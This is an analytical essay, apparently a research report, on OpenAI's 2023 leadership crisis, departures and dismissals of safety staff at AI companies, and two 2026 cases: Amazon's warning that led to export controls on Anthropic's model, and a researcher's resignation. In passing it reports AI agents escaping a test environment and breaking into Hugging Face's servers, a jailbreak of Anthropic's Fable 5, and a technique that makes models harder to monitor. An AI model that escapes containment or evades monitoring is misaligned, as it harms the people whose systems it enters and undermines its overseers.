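Employees also had a common financial interest. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's firing put the sale at risk. It went ahead after he returned. During the crisis, the chief operating officer estimated that compensating employees for their equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's holding or $29 billion with it. The $25 billion averages more than $30 million per employee, excluding Sutskever, although a few people certainly held far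 more than others. Money gave almost everyone at OpenAI a reason to want the crisis over quickly, but it can't account for everything, because people at other companies have defended dismissed founders without such a sale at stake.

Newsday reported that Microsoft offered jobs to all 770 OpenAI employees, which made their threat to leave believable. People who quit over a colleague's dismissal normally lose their salary and their project, but OpenAI's staff could expect to keep both, along with the same boss. In terms of the threshold model, the offer lowered the number of colleagues each person needed to see sign before signing too.

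Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI. Fortune (2023) explained that investors had little formal say but a great deal of influence, because they provided the capital. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Zilis testified that Nadella described his company as "below them, above them, around them". At the trial, Nadella said he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors for OpenAI if Altman returned. They rejected at least two, and one later joined the board. He described their input as suggestions, but the board could hardly have treated it like anyone else's, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers.

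Microsoft might not have gone through with hiring OpenAI's staff. Compensating them for their shares would have cost about twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, on top of their salaries. Some signatories might also have stayed if the directors had refused to resign. Nobody tested the threat, so the size of the revolt is known only from what people said they would do.

### Two directors could have refused

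After Sutskever's reversal, restoring Altman still required the votes of two of the other three directors, so any two of them could have blocked it. Under the bylaws, the directors therefore kept their formal authority despite one member's change of mind. They gave it up over the next two days, after negotiating.

The directors had good reasons to compromise. If they had refused and most of the staff had left, they would have controlled a charity with few researchers. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, Microsoft already had the right to use all of OpenAI's technology except artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks. With that technology, the same staff and Altman in charge, Microsoft might have continued much of the work outside the directors' control. A director who cared mainly about safety could reasonably have thought this worse than a compromise.

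Murati told Altman that the letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors didn't care if everyone quit. This is weak evidence of what the directors thought, since she was describing her opponents to the man they had fired. It also fits poorly with their behaviour. As early as Saturday, they had considered bringing Altman back, and D'Angelo kept bargaining after they chose Shear.

D'Angelo is the least understood of the four directors. By Monday he was the most likely to be next to agree to Altman's return, and he was the only one who kept his seat. If he had stopped negotiating, a deal would have required both Toner and McCauley to give way, so he was probably important to the timing and the terms. He was pivotal to the result only if those two would have held out without him, and neither has given a full account of that Tuesday under oath in public.

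This is the best evidence in this case that circumstances determine outcomes, but individuals had created some of those circumstances. The four directors chose to act in secret and explain almost nothing. Nadella chose to offer every OpenAI employee a job, whereas another investor might have called for calm. If the directors had published a few of their specific complaints on Friday, or had persuaded Murati to present them, Microsoft and the staff would still have had their leverage but might have used it differently.

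### What the verdict left open

On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI and its leaders because Musk had brought his claims too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Musk's claims concerned that mission, so the jury also did not decide whether Altman had misled the directors or whether they had been right to remove him.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews about the firing, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024. The firm concluded that the board had broad discretion to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without being obliged to. Altman regained a board seat that March.

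OpenAI never published a full report of the review, and Zilis testified that she was concerned the firm had not told the public what really happened. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. Before they joined the board, McCauley had doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence.

### Uber in 2017

Uber's investors forced out its founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, in a similar way in June 2017. Five large investors, including the venture capital firm Benchmark, gave him a letter demanding that he resign, and he did so within hours. Benchmark had a seat on the board and had backed Kalanick since the company's early years, so its demand was a reversal by an insider. More than 1,000 of about 14,000 employees signed a petition for his return, but Uber appointed a new chief executive that August, and Kalanick never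 got the job back.

The five investors who turned against Kalanick at Uber held about 40% of the votes and could also make it harder for the company to raise more money. At OpenAI the directors had the votes, but the suppliers of its money and computing power backed Altman. Uber's staff were also much less united than OpenAI's, and only about 7% signed the petition. No other company had offered to hire them all with Kalanick in charge. Months of public scandal about Uber's workplace had given them some idea of why he had to go, whereas OpenAI's employees had been given one vague sentence about why Altman was fired.

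Uber was a much larger company in a different business, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most. Microsoft's internal records could help show how likely OpenAI's staff were to leave. If Microsoft had approved the money to compensate them, the directors were probably right to believe that most of the staff would leave if the board refused to reinstate Altman. If it had not, Toner and McCauley may have had more room to hold out than they knew.

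## Departures and dismissals at AI companies, 2020–2026

Most people who object to what an AI company is doing are not on its board. They can argue, sign a letter, talk to outsiders or leave, and the company can fire them. If individuals decide such disputes, losing a key person should change what the company does next, whereas if circumstances decide them, the company should replace that person and carry on much as before. On the third view, the effect depends on whether the company needs that person's consent, skill or silence. Objectors who leave usually keep working in the same field, so a rival, an auditor or a government may benefit from their departure.

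### The exit that built a competitor

In December 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and six colleagues announced at a staff video meeting that they were leaving. OpenAI cut off their email and locked their laptops before the meeting ended. The seven had already been planning a company in a private group chat, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. According to 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), the two sides discussed how many employees Amodei could take, how long they would avoid recruiting from each other and whether they could criticise each other in public.

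Anthropic's founders gave mild public explanations for leaving OpenAI. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that Dario Amodei wanted to build a more trusted model. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a 2022 interview in which Amodei's sister Daniela, another founder, said the group wanted to work together on AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on.

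In private Amodei was much harsher. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* summarises in Chinese an account in The Atlantic for which the journalist Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people. According to Roose, Amodei had come to see Altman as a two-faced manipulator and disliked OpenAI's commercial turn. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had discussed raising money by auctioning rights to OpenAI's future technology to governments, and Amodei wrote to them that this would worsen an arms race. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling such technology to any country. Later, when Microsoft was negotiating a $1 billion investment, Amodei insisted that it have no veto over a sale of OpenAI, because he wanted to protect the charter's promise to help a careful rival. Altman told him Microsoft would not agree, and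 Amodei counted this among the times Altman had misled him.

Ambition played a part too. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by Keach Hagey, describes Amodei trying to keep Brockman away from the language models and resenting his own exclusion from a meeting with Barack Obama. Ambition and distrust are compatible, since someone who distrusts his bosses will also want more control. But if Amodei was mainly frustrated by a lack of recognition, more of it might have kept him at OpenAI, whereas if he mainly thought Altman was dishonest, he would probably have stayed only if Altman had left.

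Supporters of the split argue that it put a company led by safety-minded people among the few that build the most capable models, where it can set an example. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and by May 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable policies. But the British government was also pressing companies for safety policies before its November 2023 summit, so the rivals might have written theirs anyway.

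The opposing argument is that the split created a race. Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. The head of an AI benchmarking company told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa.

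ChatGPT must have been mostly finished if OpenAI could release it in two weeks. The news about Anthropic therefore brought the release forward, but nobody has shown by how much, and it may have been weeks or many months. Even a short delay would have postponed the rush of investment that ChatGPT set off.

If Amodei and the other founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would probably have gone on building larger models there, perhaps faster than either company managed alone. Amodei had been a leading figure behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and in 2017 he had written a 26-page essay arguing that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of scale. OpenAI would have had one less reason to rush its products out, though it would still have faced competition from Google. The evidence that the split sped up releases is therefore stronger than the evidence that it sped up the research behind them.

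Anthropic has since come under the commercial pressure that its founders disliked at OpenAI. According to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*, it listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and closed the day worth about $1.27 trillion, with each of its seven founders holding shares worth more than $20 billion. It also has its own dissenters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices.

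### The end of a team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. It had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune (2024) reported the following May that both leaders had resigned and that two other safety researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had left earlier that year. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its work into other groups.

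Leike's explanation for leaving suggests that the team was in trouble before its two leaders resigned. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling to get computing power. If he was right, the company's loss of interest caused both the resignations and the team's end, and the resignations may only have made that end come sooner. The case would then be a weaker example than it appears of key-person dependence, in which a safeguard works only while one particular person supports it.

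Both men stayed in the field. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May, and Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June. Lawfare argued that the exits made it harder to dismiss the board's earlier distrust of Altman as ordinary corporate politics, because researchers worried about AI risk had few better places to work than OpenAI. That is a fair inference, although Leike's quick move suggests that he gave up less by leaving than he would have a few years earlier, before Anthropic existed.

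Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for artificial general intelligence, left that October partly to be heard. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had placed growing limits on what he could publish. He also thought that people dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from inside the industry. The economist Tom Cunningham left later, telling colleagues that his research team was becoming an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer rejected that charge, according to Windows Central. OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team when he left and moved its members to other teams, while Cunningham's exit led to no visible change.

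### One refusal and a contract term

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise it or to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although by his own estimate his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

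In mid-May Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, exposed the agreements. Altman apologised and said he had not known that OpenAI could take back people's shares, but Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that allowed it to do so. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their shares. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

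Kokotajlo had no vote and no staff, but OpenAI needed his silence. Its agreement with departing employees would stay secret only if everyone who left kept quiet, and he could speak freely because he had not signed it. Someone else would probably have refused eventually, since even a small chance of refusal adds up over many departures, but each month of delay would have put more people under the agreement.

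Other former employees also spoke to Piper, and the resignations of Sutskever and Leike that same week had already drawn reporters' attention to OpenAI. Without Kokotajlo, the company would probably have dropped the terms later, but it might also have resisted longer if reporters had been paying less attention.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Daniel Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for protection for people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

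The letter described no particular incident. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic to people who warn about problems before they happen, but found the safety argument a bit tedious at a time when language models had amused people more than frightened them. The letter's effect is harder to trace than the effect of Kokotajlo's refusal, because OpenAI had already dropped its worst contract terms and later whistleblower laws had many other supporters.

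### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published its findings in late August.

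On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied the next day that it had fired them for a "breach of trust" after finding they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

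Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a different reason for each dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He considered that communication his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they add that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation.

Balesni had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models monitorable, meaning people can check a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. He said he had coordinated with directors and senior executives and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she had asked the IT department to remove the access, that it had failed to do so, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

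Both sides agree that Korbak's job included dealing with METR and that Wang opened an email that was not meant for her. They mainly disagree about what the rules allowed. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say they were unclear or still changing. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct without giving specifics and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says the company told him.

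OpenAI may also have been looking for a leaker. On 1 September The Information had published an article about a technique that could make the company's models harder to monitor. The three deny being its source and point out that the article harmed their own work. A search for the source could have led OpenAI to examine many employees' messages and find other violations, but the company has not said this happened.

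In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. By Aschenbrenner's account, relayed in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the main official charge concerned a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers, but the company told him it was firing him instead of warning him because of a memo he had written about OpenAI's security. In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

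The resemblance between these cases may mean that OpenAI uses rule violations as a pretext for removing critics. The leak cases may have a less sinister explanation. Safety researchers consult outsiders more than most employees do, so even fair enforcement of confidentiality rules would catch them more often. Either way, their colleagues learn that talking to outsiders is risky. If OpenAI's main concern was confidentiality, it could have reduced that effect by telling staff exactly which rule each person broke.

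### Leaving and threatening to leave

| Case | What changed | How much depended on the people who left |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2020–21 | The field gained a competitor | A great deal for Anthropic's existence, less for the pace of research |
| Sutskever and Leike, 2024 | OpenAI dissolved a team | Perhaps only the timing |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | OpenAI withdrew a contract term | Probably the timing |
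| "Right to Warn", 2024 | No company rule that one can trace to it | Unclear |
| Brundage, 2024 | OpenAI disbanded a team | Unclear |
| Cunningham | Nothing visible | Little, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Nothing visible beyond staff fears | Too early to judge |

None of these exits clearly made OpenAI more cautious about building or releasing a model. Critics of resignation would expect this, because leaving removes objectors from an organisation. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at OpenAI had left. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on those who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. In Granovetter's terms, the first to leave probably have low thresholds, and without them the next protest may never start.

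OpenAI still had many objectors two years later. According to the fired researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about the speed of AI development. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had all joined or rejoined the company after the exits of 2024, so it had evidently kept hiring people willing to disagree with it. But the company had grown several times over since 2023, and the 394 signers were a far smaller share of its staff than those who signed the letter that helped bring Altman back.

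The opposite claim is that objectors have influence because they might leave. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) argues that top researchers are so scarce that executives have to take their views into account. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of these researchers had criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Employees say they helped bring this about, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. The company credits what it was seeing in its own technology, and Curi's sources say executives were also responding to a political backlash, which could have influenced the researchers too.

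Each objector who leaves a company weakens the threat that the remaining objectors can make. Suppose a policy is worth $500 million to a company, and each researcher who quits over it would cost the company $60 million. If ten are ready to quit, the company would lose $600 million and should drop the policy. If two of the ten have already left over something else, the remaining eight can threaten a loss of only $480 million, and the policy goes ahead. The two who left may have been right to go, but they would have had more effect on this decision by staying.

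The calculation assumes that the company believes a threat to leave and can't easily replace the people who make it. Earlier exits make the threat more believable because they show that people do leave. A competitor that is hiring also helps, so Amodei and his colleagues probably gave those who stayed at OpenAI more leverage by founding Anthropic. Safety researchers have more trouble with the second assumption. A company that loses capabilities researchers falls behind its rivals, but its leaders may be relieved when a critic of its safety practices leaves. Curi's account appeared the day after the dismissals became public, and those dismissals suggest that the leverage she describes does not protect everyone.

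The file from OpenAI's investigation and the written policies in force in the summer of 2026 would show what the three researchers did and whether a rule forbade it. METR could check part of this independently, because it presumably has its own copies of Korbak's messages. It would also help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed people for similar lapses when they had no disagreement with it over safety. Testing the wider claims about leaving would require a record of all the safety researchers who have joined or left the large AI companies since 2020, including those who left quietly, what each had objected to, and what the company then did.

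## Can one insider move a government? Two tests from 2026

Staff who object to an AI company's actions can only ask it to change, but a government can order it to. In June 2026 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, privately told American officials about a weakness in Anthropic's newest model, and about a day later the government forced the model off the market. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Dozens of members of Congress called for action, but by early December none of the main bills on advanced AI had become law.

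It is unclear whether officials would have behaved differently without either man, so the two cases are weak evidence that a private word with the right official works better than a public protest. In June, the National Security Agency was already pressing for action against Anthropic, and a single government department could act without asking Congress. In September, a new law needed the approval of both chambers of Congress, and House leaders showed no interest in one.

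### A call about something else

Jassy was an insider only in a loose sense. He had no post at Anthropic or in the government, but Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, and Amazon researchers were testing Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, in the week of its release. Fable 5 was a general-use version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards against hacking. Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos 5 because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and told Anthropic.

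*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, uses interviews with more than half a dozen people to reconstruct what followed. On Thursday 11 June, two days after the release, Jassy was on a scheduled call with White House officials about another subject. When he mentioned the jailbreak, they encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, which he did that day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. This account comes partly from people familiar with Amazon, which has an interest in showing that Jassy was not singling out a company it part-owns.

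Bessent was a good person to tell. He was leading the administration's response to Mythos, because hackers using such a model might threaten the financial system. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had already been receptive to his concerns about Mythos.

On Friday officials told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes and no earlier warning that the government saw a threat to national security. Amodei argued in a series of calls that the jailbreak was narrow. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required government approval before any foreign national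 could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, and some of its own employees were foreign nationals. By 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

### Pressure that was already there

The government may have responded quickly to Jassy's call because it was already prepared to act, rather than because the call was decisive. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The company had also spent months in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain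 risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who complained that week. The technology news site GeekWire cites a report that at least five companies raised concerns on Thursday night and Friday. Suppose each of five warnings independently had a 30% chance of provoking the order. The chance that at least one would do so is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Without Amazon's warning it is still 76% (1 − 0.7⁴), so Amazon's would have added only 7 percentage points.

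The five warnings were probably not independent, though. If the other companies were reacting to Amazon's discovery, some might not have given warnings without it. Amazon's warning also carried unusual weight. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the source of the jailbreak report a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government. Officials could have dismissed a rival's complaint as self-interested, but Amazon stood to lose money if the government damaged Anthropic. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarises a Politico report that Amodei's arguments did not persuade officials, who thought Amazon's findings gave them "proof".

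It matters whether Jassy volunteered the information. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), an earlier Fortune article, cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If the source is right, officials were already looking for problems and could have asked another company. Both accounts may be true, since Amazon could have been testing Fable at the government's request while Jassy happened to be on a call about something else.

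Outside experts doubted that the finding was serious. Anthropic said the method mostly consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. The founder of a cybersecurity firm told The Wall Street Journal that what Amazon had obtained was still far from dangerous. The warning had its effect even though no one had established that the jailbreak made Fable more dangerous than its competitors.

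Amodei's refusal also contributed, though it probably affected the legal form of the shutdown more than it affected Fable's users. Sacks said that the administration issued the order reluctantly after Amodei declined to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's reaction to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials said they had spent hours asking for cooperation, which fits the 90-minute deadline if it came late in those talks. If Amodei had given in, customers would still have lost Fable that evening. But Mythos 5 might have stayed available, and the government would not have made its first use of export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

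Jassy's call most likely determined when the government acted and which flaw it cited. It's less likely that Anthropic would have avoided government action that summer without him. He also had little control over the result. He had reportedly warned about every leading model, but the government restricted only Anthropic's. An official explained to Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level.

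### Eighteen days

The export controls lasted from 12 to 30 June. During that time, the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as largely a return to the earlier situation, with some new promises from Anthropic. The company would let federal reviewers test its most capable models before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

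These promises changed less than they seem to. Anthropic had said on 12 June that it worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. The main difference was that Anthropic now knew what could happen if officials were unhappy. The official who spoke to Axios said that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release, although Congress had passed no law requiring this.

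A court might have ended the controls sooner, but Anthropic complied and negotiated. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, discusses the order's unusual legal basis in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" because the government was relying on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Lutnick could issue the order without a vote, so a warning that convinced a few officials was enough to bring it about.

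Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". A researcher who finds a jailbreak may now hesitate to put it in writing, or may report it only to the model's developer.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation in a thread of seven posts on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He said he was leaving the industry.

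The researcher's argument was more careful than the headlines. He called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on it, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an Axios interview. This is the argument from circumstances, and it implies that his departure would change little unless someone outside the companies acted.

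Alignment researchers at Anthropic, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said of Anthropic, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years". Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and nobody can reliably measure such a risk. But because he still worked at the company, his estimate made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

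The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 announcement that he was leaving OpenAI, which would have had about 6 million. A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several. Even so, no earlier departure from an AI company seems to have reached so many people so quickly.

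Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Paddo concludes that the two never disagreed about the facts. They still disagreed about what to do. Someone can accept a 10% risk of extinction and think it safer for Anthropic to stay in the race than to leave it to others. The exchange made the danger more believable to outsiders but did not settle which of them had drawn the right conclusion from it.

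Critics questioned how much Coxon knew, what he wanted and who was backing him. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, which is too short to learn how a company makes most of its safety decisions but long enough to learn what colleagues think. Hubinger and Marks confirmed his claim about colleagues' views. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. They would have vested shortly before Anthropic listed its shares in November. This is good evidence that he was not acting for money, at least from Anthropic, although he could have been sincere and still wrong. If backers helped to publicise his resignation, that might explain some of the attention it received, but not why serving employees agreed with him.

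### One resignation and 1,171 signatures

Before Coxon resigned, 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that lawmakers reacted more broadly to Coxon than to earlier statements from OpenAI and Anthropic staff. Some of the lawmakers who spoke up were not usually forceful in debates about AI. On the face of it, Coxon had influenced lawmakers more than the statement's signatories had.

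There are several possible reasons. A person who gives up money and explains why is easier to interview and remember than a list of names. Coxon also wrote about death, while the statement was about pace. People usually give up much less by signing a petition than by resigning, so each signature is weaker evidence of how strongly someone feels.

Earlier events had also prepared readers for Coxon's post. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, METR had published its findings in late August, and other companies' models had entered outside systems during tests. A member of Congress who read the post in September had probably already heard that AI agents could escape from a test, which made the rest of Coxon's warning easier to believe. The same post might have attracted far less interest in May.

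The petition may have helped Coxon too, because it showed privately worried employees that others shared their concern. In the threshold model, the people who responded to Coxon probably had low thresholds by September. Hubinger wrote that he and others "really do earnestly believe" in the danger, and he had presumably believed in it for some time. Coxon gave him an occasion to say so to a much larger audience.

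Coxon's resignation persuaded colleagues to repeat his warning more readily than to follow his example. Hubinger and Marks agreed with him but kept their jobs. This limited the pressure on Anthropic, which lost one pretraining researcher and could hire another. The company did postpone its next large training run that November, but Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

If Coxon had stayed, the wave of attention would probably still have come, but later or in several smaller waves, because many employees shared his views and the companies kept having accidents. Three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, which gave reporters another story about insiders and risk. But the dismissals involved a dispute over confidential information, and without Coxon, reporters might have treated them as a matter of one company's rules.

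### What moved in Washington

Congressional attention shifted first. On 9 September Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, called for a special session of Congress on AI. By 11 September dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had demanded urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). But the senior Democrat on one committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

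Proposals followed within days, but several of them had begun earlier.

| Step | When it became public | Sign that it began before Coxon's post |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's call for mandatory national safety rules | 9 September | It came after some of OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue |
| A bill from senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar | Cruz mentioned it by 10 September | Thune said in late July that he had worked on it "for quite a while" |
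| A special committee of Congress on AI | By 11 September | Representative Ted Lieu had also suggested it privately, but the date is unclear |
| A ban on superintelligence | Promised by 11 September, introduced that month | Its sponsors were ready to promise it within three days |
| The White House accord | 29 September | Anthropic had called for industry-wide rules in June |

The Cruz bill is the clearest case. It had a better chance of passing than most because Thune, who led the Republican majority in the Senate, was involved. Thune was working on it at least five weeks before Coxon resigned, so Coxon can't have caused him to start writing it, though Coxon may have made Cruz more willing to talk about it on television.

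The resignation's effect on the superintelligence ban is harder to judge. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill later in September. As Reason reported in November, it would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Legislators rarely design a new department in a few days, so some of the drafting had probably begun before the resignation. The resignation could still have led them to introduce the bill sooner or make it stricter.

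The leaders who control the House agenda did not change their position. The House had four more working days before the November elections, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use floor time for a narrow bill on data centres. He gave no sign of wanting a broader AI law. Even if many ordinary members support a bill, it cannot pass unless the leaders schedule a vote or a majority of the House forces one. Many Democrats spoke of taking up AI in 2027 if they won control of a chamber.

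President Trump dismissed the fears, but on 29 September he and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

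The accord came three weeks after Coxon's post, so a connection is plausible, but the export controls imposed on Anthropic three months before the accord may have mattered more. In June Anthropic had said it hoped its new arrangement with the government would become the basis of rules for the whole industry. Every AI company had also seen the government shut down a rival's best model on a Friday evening, which made any promise to that government less voluntary than it sounds. On this reading, Jassy's call contributed to the accord by helping show what the government could do, even if he never intended that. Coxon's post may have given both sides a reason to announce something soon.

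Binding federal law did not change. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law, and neither had the Sanders and Casar ban. The three, which the publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), were Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The New York City Council also held a hearing on AI, but it created no rules.

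Three months is a short time for Congress, so this doesn't prove that Coxon's effect was small. Public alarm sometimes leads to a law years later, once a majority changes or another accident happens. The attention may also fade. If Congress passes a law in 2027, Coxon's supporters will be able to credit his post, but supporters of anyone else who warned about AI in 2026 will be able to credit that person's warning too.

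### Why the two cases are hard to compare

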